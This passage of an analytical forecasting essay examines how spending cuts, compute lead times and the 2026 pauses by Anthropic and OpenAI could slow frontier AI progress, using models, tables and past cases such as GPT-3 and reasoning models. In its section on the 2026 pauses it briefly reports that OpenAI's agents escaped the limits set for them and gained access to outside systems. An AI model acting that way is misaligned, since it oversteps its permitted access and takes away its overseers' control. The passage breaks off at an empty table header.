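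The derivation assumes that a developer adds to its training each year, which matters when spending is cut suddenly. Many forecasting models instead multiply all the computation ever used in training by the efficiency of today's algorithms. If the modeller applies a tenfold cut to that total, the developer's best AI model immediately becomes ten times worse, although the developer still has it. If the modeller does not cut the total, each new algorithm improves training runs that finished years ago, and the cut slows progress by only about half or less. In the derivation above, the rate of progress falls tenfold at first, then partly recovers as better algorithms make the remaining chips more productive.

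The sixfold figure could still be too low. The model assumes that a developer can always build on its existing system, but some advances require training a new one from scratch. With a tenth of the computation, a developer would need algorithms ten times as efficient just to match its old system. If algorithmic efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, that would take nearly two years. Having fewer experiments to learn from would make it take longer.

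On the other hand, the model cuts training, experiments and AI research agents in equal proportion, and a developer could probably do better by choosing what to protect. If the cut applied to its whole budget, the developer could also serve fewer customers and keep more chips for research. About half of OpenAI's computation went to customers in 2025, so the company could shift a good deal to research, though it would lose revenue.

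The sixfold figure also compares two developers whose computation has stopped growing. The cut would have a larger effect measured against the current trend, in which computation grows every year. In the AI Futures Model, stopping growth causes a delay even without a cut. With the settings preferred by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's builders, AI can do all of a developer's coding in 2030. If research compute stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039. If it stops growing at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, about a year late, because the developer has had two more years of growth and has much less left to do.

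Assumptions other than spending can also move the model's dates this far. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), with no change in spending, Kokotajlo's date for full coding automation slips by five years, to 2034, if the time horizon grows exponentially rather than faster than exponentially. When the builders replaced their earlier model, the median date for a similar milestone became about five years later. They attribute about one of those years to assuming slower growth in the leading developer's computation and staff, and another to including experiment compute for the first time.

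### How long a decision takes to matter

These models start from the computation a developer has, but companies decide on much of it years earlier. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how the wait grows with the size of the investment:

| What a developer must do | Size of investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
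| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year of waiting, which slows growth because investors want to see returns from one round of building before they pay for a larger one. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing hardware in 2025, and that total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch estimates that the longer waits would delay this to about 2035.

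The rule is rough. When Epoch discusses how the rule might be wrong, it compares waits that grow by four months with each tenfold increase to waits that grow by eight, both less than the year it gives elsewhere. Projects also vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta expects its much larger Hyperion site to take four to five years, until late 2029 or 2030. A government that treated AI as a wartime project could probably shorten the waits by paying for more at once.

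So far the slowdown hasn't appeared in OpenAI's budget, which was due to grow about threefold in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* is also more optimistic, and argues that exponential growth in computation, investment and energy will likely continue to 2030. But it names a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend, so the trend still depends partly on investors' choices.

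Because of these waits, a forecaster has to ask what kind of decision someone is making. If companies decided in December 2026 to start no more very large data centres, the growth of research compute would begin to slow in about 2029. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, it would reach one working month in spring 2027, long before that decision could affect it. The decisions that could still affect a forecast for 2027 mostly concern chips that already exist, such as whether to use them for research, use them for customers, or pause their use.

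The waits also make cuts quicker than increases. A developer can stop using its chips for research in a day, and a government can order it to. If the same developer wants ten times as many chips, it needs new buildings, power and perhaps factories, however much money it has. A forecaster looking one or two years ahead should therefore worry more about decisions that push progress below the trend than about decisions that push it above. The exception is that a developer can quickly expand research by giving it more of the chips it already has. Epoch thinks frontier developers could in this way keep increasing training computation fivefold a year for another year or two, even if their total stock of chips grew more slowly.

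### Models in which investment responds

Forecasters who use any of these methods have to supply a path for spending, whereas Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates one. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into hardware and algorithms, which increase effective compute. More effective compute lets AI take over more of the work that people do, so the economy produces more. Higher output then provides more money to invest in AI and more reason to invest it.

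An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize a typical household's total consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. Building capacity quickly costs extra, which keeps investment from jumping to its ideal level. By default, the planner knows exactly what each investment will bring, but users can make the planner uncertain about how much computation automation requires, which would tend to reduce investment.

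GATE's planner would invest far more than anyone does. Epoch's analysis of lead times notes that GATE puts the best level of AI investment today at $25 trillion, and calls the figure dubious because real investors don't know what their returns would be and would lose enormous sums if they overestimated them. Some of GATE's simplifications probably inflate the figure. As Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges, the model assumes that AI without a body can perfectly replace human workers at every task, which makes automation look easier and more profitable than it is likely to be.

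Even if the level is wrong, a model of this kind can show that the effect of a spending cut may grow or shrink after the first year. Suppose developers reinvest a fixed share of their revenue. If a 1% cut this year makes products worse and so lowers next year's spending by k%, the losses over all years add up to 1 + k + k² + …, or 1 / (1 − k). With k at 0.5, the total loss is twice the original cut. GATE's planner would instead tend to make up for a temporary cut. Effective compute would be scarcer and another dollar of it worth more, so the planner would raise investment as fast as the extra cost of building quickly allowed.

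Real investors could do either. If a developer had cut spending because of a security problem, investors might see a chance to buy chips cheaply and restore the old path. If it had cut spending because of weak sales, they would probably cut further. A forecaster who feeds a fixed spending path into the model of Whitfill and colleagues must first assume how investors would respond, and usually doesn't state that assumption.

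Because the models take different things as given, the same decision enters each of them in a different place:

| Model | What the forecaster supplies | What the model calculates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth of research compute | Algorithmic progress and the time horizon | Half the compute growth gives half the horizon growth |
| AI Futures Model | Computation and staff of the leading developer | Algorithmic progress, and AI's share of research | A tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold |
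| Epoch AI's lead times | Past growth of computing hardware, and the wait at each scale | When larger clusters arrive | A trillion-dollar cluster around 2035, not 2030 |
| *GATE* | Preferences, technology and the cost of building quickly | Investment, automation and economic output | Investment rises as AI becomes more useful |

A forecaster can test a budget cut in the model of Whitfill and colleagues by entering a new spending path. In GATE, the forecaster has to change whatever would cause the cut, such as investors' beliefs about returns, or else override the planner. GATE is more complete in that it includes causes of spending, but its optimization would not produce a refusal to make a profitable investment because a chief executive was worried about safety or a president wanted votes. In all four models, the forecaster would have to add such a refusal from outside.

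None of the four models represents competition between developers either. Whitfill and colleagues project OpenAI alone, the AI Futures Model follows the leading developer, and GATE has one planner for the whole economy. If OpenAI halved its research compute, these models could estimate how far OpenAI would fall behind its own trend, but not whether Anthropic or Google would keep the frontier on that trend.

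## If one developer slows down, does the frontier slow down?

A developer that stops work falls behind its own trend, but the frontier slows only until another developer overtakes it. How long that takes depends on how far ahead the developer was when it stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work in 2026, so forecasters have a few real cases to compare with the theory.

### A model of leads and pauses

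Suppose every developer makes one month of progress per month, and the frontier is whatever the most advanced developer can build. Developer A leads developer B by L months, so B can build today what A could build L months ago. If A pauses for D months, it delays the frontier by D or L months, whichever is smaller.

If developer A leads developer B by three months and pauses for six weeks, the frontier is delayed by six weeks and A keeps half its lead. If A pauses for six months, B catches up after three months and then advances the frontier itself. The frontier is delayed by only three months, and A restarts three months behind B. A year-long pause would leave A nine months behind without delaying the frontier any further.

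If B pauses instead, the frontier loses nothing, however long B stops for, because A is still working.

A joint pause works like a pause by one large developer. If A and B stop together, and the best developer outside their agreement is three months behind A, they can delay the frontier by three months at most.

One rule covers all these cases. Let g be the number of months by which a developer trails the leader, and D the number of months it spends paused. That developer reaches any later milestone g + D months after the leader would have reached it with no pauses at all. The frontier gets there when the first developer does, so

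delay to the frontier = the smallest value of g + D among all developers

Pauses can therefore slow the frontier even if they don't coincide. Suppose A and B are level, with everyone else far behind. B pauses for six weeks in September, and the frontier stays on schedule because A is still working. Then A pauses for six weeks in November, and B only just catches up by the time A restarts. The frontier ends up six weeks late, as it would have if both had paused together. If B hadn't paused in September, it would have kept the frontier moving during A's pause.

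Whether the leading developer slows down or stops, it can delay the frontier by no more than its lead. If it has a three-month lead and works at half speed, a rival that keeps its pace catches up after six months, and the frontier is then three months late.

### How long the leads are

In November 2026 Amodei said that the leading American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If "a few months" means three, the rule gives these delays to the frontier:

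| Who pauses | For 6 weeks | For 6 months | For 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader, with a rival 3 months behind | 6 weeks | 3 months | 3 months |
| Any developer that is not leading | None | None | None |
| All US developers, with China 6 months behind | 6 weeks | 6 months | 6 months |
| All US developers, with China 12 months behind | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |

Epoch AI's capability index offers a rough check on the American figure. Since early 2024, the median model to top the index has stayed there for about seven weeks. If a typical record-holder had never come out, users would have waited about that long for another model to beat the old record. The usual lead over a rival is longer if some of these models were overtaken by another from the same company, as may have happened. Companies can also be further ahead with models they haven't released. Even so, three months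 looks somewhat high.

The Chinese gap is harder to estimate. The six- or seven-month lag that Epoch finds for open-weight models on cybersecurity is at the short end of Amodei's range. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that one of them, Kimi K3, startled Silicon Valley in July by approaching American frontier performance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, however, puts the American lead above Amodei's figure, especially if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further itself.

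In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to make AI safer. In the simple model, American developers acting together would gain only six to 12 months before a Chinese developer took the lead. Amodei also wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead. The model implies that it would if China doesn't slow down too, because every month of delay shortens that lead by a month.

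### When followers copy the leader

A follower can progress faster by reading the leader's papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers and avoiding the approaches it abandoned. The simple model leaves this out, because it assumes that B would progress just as fast with nobody ahead of it. If a share c of B's progress comes from copying, and A's pause leaves nothing new to copy, then B moves at 1 − c times its usual speed and closes the gap in L / (1 − c) months. If c is one half, B takes six months to close a three-month gap.

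Copying matters even more once B has caught up, because B has nobody left to copy. Suppose A pauses for a year. The frontier stands still for six months while B catches up, and then B moves it forward at half speed for the other six. By the end of the year the frontier is nine months late, compared with three months in the simple model.

If A's pause is shorter than its lead, the frontier stops advancing during the pause with or without copying. With copying, though, A loses less of its lead, since B gains only three weeks on A during a six-week pause.

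The same arithmetic could still make Amodei's target of a year or two achievable. If half of China's progress came from copying American developers, China would take 12 to 24 months to close a lead of six to 12 months. Such copying would also explain how Kimi K3 could come close to the frontier even if Mowshowitz is right to doubt that China would push the frontier far by itself.

Nobody outside the companies knows c with any precision, and it surely differs between pairs of developers. Anthropic's leaders evidently think that followers learn a good deal from them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff*, reports that the company is moving more of its research into restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets. Between Anthropic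 and OpenAI, though, c is probably well under one half, because two companies that keep overtaking each other must each be discovering a lot on their own. Chinese developers are also limited by chips. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, which would slow a Chinese developer at the front whether or not it had been copying.

The effect of a slowdown also depends on what the leader stops doing. If it pauses training but keeps releasing finished models, its rivals still have plenty to copy and close the gap at nearly full speed. Withholding finished models gives them less to copy, even if the leader continues its research.

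Theft is the extreme case, since a rival that steals a model's parameters closes the gap at once. Anthropic's stated reasons for its delay include protection against theft, so in principle the pause could help protect its lead. If that were the only aim, pausing would be a poor choice, because a six-week pause gives up half of a three-month lead for certain. It would help only if theft was otherwise more likely than not and the pause prevented it.

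### How rivals react

So far, B has kept working at its usual pace. Suppose instead that B responds when A, which is three months ahead, pauses for six months. If B pauses too, and the next developer is far enough behind, the delay doubles from three months to six. If B works 50% faster, it makes nine months of progress during the pause and ends up where the frontier would have been if A had not paused. If B works even faster, the frontier ends up further ahead than it would have been.

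A rival would find it much harder to speed up by half within six months than to stop, because new chips and data centres take a long time to arrive.

Amodei argues for acting alone because he expects rivals to follow, in what he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, job candidates choose Anthropic because of it, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after hearing this from a few candidates, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He adds that the effect is stronger when the company setting the example is in the lead, which is also the position from which a pause delays the frontier most. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic pushes the others to race by racing to the front itself to set an example.

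Events in 2026 give Amodei some support. After he committed Anthropic in September to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all backed his proposal, and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators too, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But evaluators don't delay a training run. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that the one step Anthropic took alone was to let others check its work, which is not the same as slowing down. That rivals quickly copied this easy measure is therefore little evidence of whether they would copy a harder one, such as slowing development.

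### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI acted after its agents had escaped the limits set for them and gained access to outside systems, whereas Anthropic says that no incident prompted its latest delay. Between them the two companies held back quite different things:

| When (2026) | Developer | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | The release of its Mythos model |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models it meant to deploy |
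| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of most of its capable models |
| October | OpenAI | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks |
| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research, for 14 days |

Anthropic has also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.

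Holding back a release doesn't directly delay the frontier, because the system exists and its developer can use it. But the developer can lose its commercial lead. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back for four months, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. This fits the model well if L is the lead in public products, though Amodei was defending his company's record at the time.

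GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after internal safety tests. According to a headline on overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI had listed a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 18 November on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models. Customers therefore waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new Astra model, depending on the planned October date.

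The training pauses are the better test. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said its September pause set it back against competitors, and in the model, nearly all of that setback would fall on OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic were level at the top of Epoch's index in October, so OpenAI had almost no lead, and its pause could do little to slow the frontier while Anthropic kept working. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month as the pause.

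Anthropic's delay came afterwards, so the two companies' delays may have combined, as separate pauses can. Suppose OpenAI's pauses delayed it by a month in total and Anthropic's delayed it by six weeks. If the two companies started level, the frontier would run a month late, as long as everyone else was more than a month behind. Alberto thinks the others will find it hard to catch these two, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon was not far below their models on the index in October. If Google was two weeks behind and never paused, the frontier would be only two weeks late.

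Anthropic's six-week pause may also set it back by less than six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up part of the delay, though far from all of it. But Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. If they stay there after January, the loss to capabilities research will outlast the pause. Anthropic has also said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then.

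The 14-day rule probably slows progress much less. During those two weeks Anthropic can still do capabilities research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would provide. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one, waiting 14 days to use it delays progress by a little over two days. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every developer, which on the same assumption would mean a delay of 10 to 15 days per model. The delay would grow steeply if a new model could do most of the research itself. Amodei designed the rule for that case, and compares it to the control rods in a nuclear reactor.

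Investors showed no sign of treating the delay as a serious loss. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise the essay caused. Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had chosen to put off pre-training a new frontier model "for more than a month", so a forecaster who read the filing could have known about the delay five weeks before the headlines.

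### Has any measure slowed?

The measures published by early December show faster progress. METR found that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, but that finding only covers the period up to October, so it can't reflect the delay to pre-training.

On 22 November, OpenAI published a new series that measures how well its models predict text they haven't seen (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers could use the measure to agree on a pace. The measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p across tokens (words or pieces of words), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A score of 0.99 means that the model was about as unsure as if it were choosing among e^0.99, or 2.7, equally likely tokens.

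GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In 2026 a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. A score of 0.76 means the model is choosing among about 2.1 tokens. OpenAI says the curve steepened sharply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and computation and only partly because of automation.

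In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz sees little change in OpenAI's perplexity series between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart, then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2 and a still better internal model. If OpenAI's pauses slowed this progress, the effect was too small to show in the series. But the series measures only pre-training, and the August pause affected reinforcement learning, which comes later. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested on a small amount of text.

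Even a full six-week delay would be hard to detect in the other measures. At 14 points a year, Epoch's index rises by 1.6 points in six weeks, which is less than the difference between Epoch's two scores for Claude Fable 5.1. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks, which is much less than METR's margin of error for a single recent model.

It is therefore too early to tell whether the frontier has slowed. A model that starts pre-training in January instead of November won't be ready for months. Even if it falls on the old trend line, the pauses may still have slowed the frontier, because progress was speeding up and might otherwise have put the frontier above the line.

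The gap between the two companies would be more informative than the level of the frontier, because anything that speeds up both of them cancels out. If Anthropic's next model trails OpenAI's by about six weeks more than past releases would suggest, the delay had its full effect on Anthropic. OpenAI has promised to keep publishing its scores, which will help, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that no such figures are available from other developers.

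### What a joint pause would take

American developers acting together could delay the frontier by six to 12 months, while the leader acting alone could delay it by perhaps three. They would also keep their relative positions, but each would do better still if the others stopped and it didn't. In June Anthropic promised to slow down only if every rival did the same, and Tech Trenches dismissed this as a pledge the company would never have to keep. OpenAI wants common standards for much the same reason, so that a company that takes longer over safety doesn't lose out to one that hurries.

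Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. Regulators generally treat an agreement between rivals to limit output as a cartel, whatever the motive. Amodei calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging", and Infobae reports that his plan depends on the US government granting an antitrust exemption so that competitors can talk at all.

If a law set the pace, companies wouldn't need to agree among themselves. Amodei has outlined a law that could either cap the computation companies use to improve capabilities or forbid them to train or deploy models beyond certain thresholds until their safety measures have caught up. He prefers thresholds and would have a regulator set them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also propose thresholds, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.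 Pachocki would like the industry to set a first limit using perplexity and other measures, and to cross it only after reaching a concrete milestone in monitoring what AI systems do.

A capability threshold threatens the leader's position more than a timed pause does. If every developer stops for the same three months, the leader is still ahead when they all restart. If they all have to stop at the same capability, the leader gets there first and waits while the others catch up, so it can lose its whole lead. The delay no longer depends on the size of that lead, because no company under the rule may pass the threshold. It lasts until developers meet the safety condition or someone outside the rule overtakes them. A leader that cares about its position should therefore prefer a timed pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both propose thresholds, which is some evidence that they are sincere. A cynic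 could answer that the leading companies also have the best chance of influencing where the threshold is set.

Lighter rules would reduce America's lead over China very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in November 2025 that mandatory safety testing would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. The tests themselves made up about a tenth of that increase, and staff at AI companies attributed most of the rest to complexity, personnel and delay.

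Any agreement also needs a way to catch cheating, and outsiders can't even confirm Anthropic's unilateral delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, but still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could check such dates from inside the company, as bank supervisors check a bank's books. Mowshowitz reports that evaluators have so far had less access than the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

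Evaluators would also need a measure that is comparable across developers. Developers train on different data and split text into tokens differently, so a perplexity of 0.76 at one company may not be equivalent to 0.76 at another. A cap on computation avoids this problem but does not capture improvements in efficiency. Tenobrus, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, thinks those improvements account for a large part of the recent acceleration.

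The US government could remove the legal obstacle, but President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Like the companies, his administration has so far been more willing to accept outside inspection than delay. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading companies signed in September, advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators.

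How long a joint pause by American developers could last depends on China. By Alberto's account, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Beijing has some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants both an agreement with China and tighter limits on the chips it can buy. These aims conflict diplomatically, but both follow from the model, since export controls keep the outsider further behind and an agreement would bring it into the pause. Amodei has suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT treaties that capped American and Soviet missiles, and thinks it is just at the edge of what is possible. So far, the two governments have set up only a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

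If China and everyone else who could reach the frontier joined the pause, it would delay the frontier by its full length, because nobody would be left outside it to catch up. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause on those terms. Amodei has written that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: AI's benefits, his belief that companies can build it safely, and the need to stop authoritarian states from building it first. Only the last would no longer apply if China stopped too.

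## Have single decisions changed AI's measured trends before?

It is too early to measure how the pauses of 2026 affected frontier AI, but some older decisions have had years to show up in the data. Four are well documented: OpenAI's choice to train GPT-3 at an unprecedented scale, the turn to reasoning models in 2024, OpenAI's choice to train GPT-5 with less computation than its predecessor, and the American limits on chip exports to China. For each, a forecaster would want to know what extrapolating the trend would have predicted, who decided what, what happened to the trend afterward, and how soon a rival did the same.

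### GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model that took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, according to Epoch AI. That was 163 times as much as for GPT-2, whose full version OpenAI had released less than seven months earlier. Epoch AI also found that training computation for the largest language models from outside China has grown about 4.8-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, a 163-fold increase takes more than three years. Other companies had trained models larger than GPT-2 by then, so GPT-3 exceeded the largest earlier model by less than 163-fold, but the increase was still well above the trend.

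The decision didn't take much money. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million and all the project's computation, including failed attempts, about $49 million. A core team of 25 people developed and evaluated the model. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to do the same. Rethink Priorities thinks they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with scale.

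The effect on capability is harder to see. METR's time horizon rises from about 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 9 seconds for GPT-3, a nearly fourfold gain when the usual seven-month doubling would have produced a twofold one. But the interval around GPT-2's figure runs from zero to 8 seconds, so the difference is weak evidence of a jump. GPT-3 is one of only three models that METR (2026) uses for the years before 2023, so the decision to build it helped create the capability trend as well as breaking the trend in computation. Anyone who extends the capability trend therefore assumes that developers will keep making equally bold decisions.

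How long rivals took to catch up with GPT-3 depends on whether catching up means training a better model or replicating GPT-3 itself. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after GPT-3 appeared, but didn't publish it until December 2021. Outsiders who relied on publications would therefore have overestimated OpenAI's lead by about a year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, came out 23 months after the original. By then the final training run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's had, partly because newer chips were up to six times as efficient.

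### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, typically on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Two months later, The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever predicts a new AI "age of discovery"* relayed reports that the leading companies were getting disappointing results from ever-larger models. Altman said that OpenAI would focus on o1 and its successors. Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind were trying similar methods, and had much the same reason to do so as OpenAI.

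Epoch AI fits one line to the record-setting models of the older kind, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The older models gained about 6 points a year on its index and the reasoning models 14. For mid-December 2024 the old line gives about 134, with a 90% range of 129 to 139. OpenAI's o1, the full version of o1-preview, scored 142.7 that month. Extended to June 2026, the old line reaches 144, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162. (These scores predate a change that Epoch made to the index's method in November 2026.)

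Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up. The horizons doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The first rate is equivalent to 3.6-fold growth per year and the last to 17-fold. Part of this speed-up depends on METR's choice of tasks. When METR revised the tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. On the older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 is 109 days, and more recent estimates of the doubling time are mostly closer to four months.

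It is less clear that reasoning models caused the change, because progress on Epoch AI's index seems to have sped up before o1-preview came out. When Epoch AI fitted the index with a line that bends once, its best estimate for the bend was 8 April 2024, five months before the release. Progress rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at the bend. The 90% interval for its date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, ending more than three weeks before the release. METR's time horizons fit the explanation better, with a bend in October 2024.

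Some of the mismatch may come from the method. Epoch's fit requires the two straight segments to meet, so it can't include a sudden jump. If capability jumps, the best-fitting bent line starts to rise more steeply before the jump. Epoch's separate lines for older and reasoning models stand at 132.6 and 137.3 on 12 September 2024, a gap of 4.7 points, and their slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. The lines cross 4.7 / 7.8 = 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024, so a fit that has to join them will tend to place the bend months before the jump.

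However, progress in non-reasoning models had also sped up. Their best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the following year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accounted for 3.5 of those points in June 2024, before anyone had released a reasoning model. Scores for single models are uncertain by several points, and the first year looks flat partly because GPT-4 had been so far ahead. Still, something other than reasoning models was probably speeding up progress before September. Developers may have been using more reinforcement learning in models they didn't present as reasoning models.

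Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested the explanation, by fitting eight kinds of curve to data from earlier models and checking how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, separate lines for older and reasoning models did best, with a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. But some smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure, so the speed-up could have been gradual. On the fourth measure, a coding test called WeirdML that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line did best. That may mean the gains are concentrated in the kinds of work that developers target with reinforcement learning, though the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

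The shift to reasoning models probably caused the jump in late 2024 and much of the steeper slope since. It is impossible to tell from these curves how much reinforcement learning contributed, because models began to use more computation per answer in the same few months.

Rivals caught up quickly. These are the scores of the main early reasoning models on both measures:

| Model | Developer | Released | Months after o1-preview | Epoch's index | METR's time horizon |
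|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 135.8 | 22 minutes |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 3.2 | 142.7 | 39 minutes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 139.7 | 27 minutes |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google DeepMind | 21 January 2025 | 4.3 | 136.2 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | 141.8 | 56 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 6.6 | 144.6 | – |

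DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, matched o1-preview after a little over four months, and Anthropic matched it after five and a half. Google then took first place on the index three and a half months after o1 was released.

These dates help separate the effect of reasoning methods from the effect of OpenAI releasing them first. By June 2026 the index was about 19 points above the old trend line. Reasoning methods and everything that came with them account for that gap. If OpenAI had never released a reasoning model, and its rivals had still released theirs on the same dates, the steeper trend would have started four to five and a half months later. At 14 points a year, the index would now be 5 or 6 points lower. On this assumption, OpenAI's decision accounts for less than a third of the gap.

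### GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained each numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the pattern. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10^25, a fifteenth as much, though the true figure could be three times higher or lower.

OpenAI had recently tried to stay on the trend. *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company was "aiming for another 10x jump" with GPT-4.5 and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips. The model came out in February 2025 and was met with disappointment. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* compared it with eight of Meta's Llama 3 models and concluded that GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4 by at least as much as expected from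 the extra computation. But smaller models had improved more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 141.8 on Epoch's index against 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, had until then used about a hundredth as much computation as pre-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training would roughly match one with $200 million of pre-training. OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time. Anthropic was ahead in coding, and people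 had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023, so OpenAI used a smaller model and released it in August.

Chip supply also limited the choice. A run of 10^27 operations would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when it also needed them for customers and experiments. The company could have waited another year for more chips and then trained a much larger model, as Transformer points out, but it decided an earlier release mattered more.

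Measured capability hardly registered the change. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, and the fitted line for that day gives 150.1. Epoch fixes GPT-5's score at exactly 150 to set the scale, but that doesn't force the model onto the line, since the other record-holders could have been well above or below it. METR's horizons, here on its original tasks, show the same contrast over a longer period:

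| Model | Released | Training computation (operations) | Increase over the previous model | Time horizon | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
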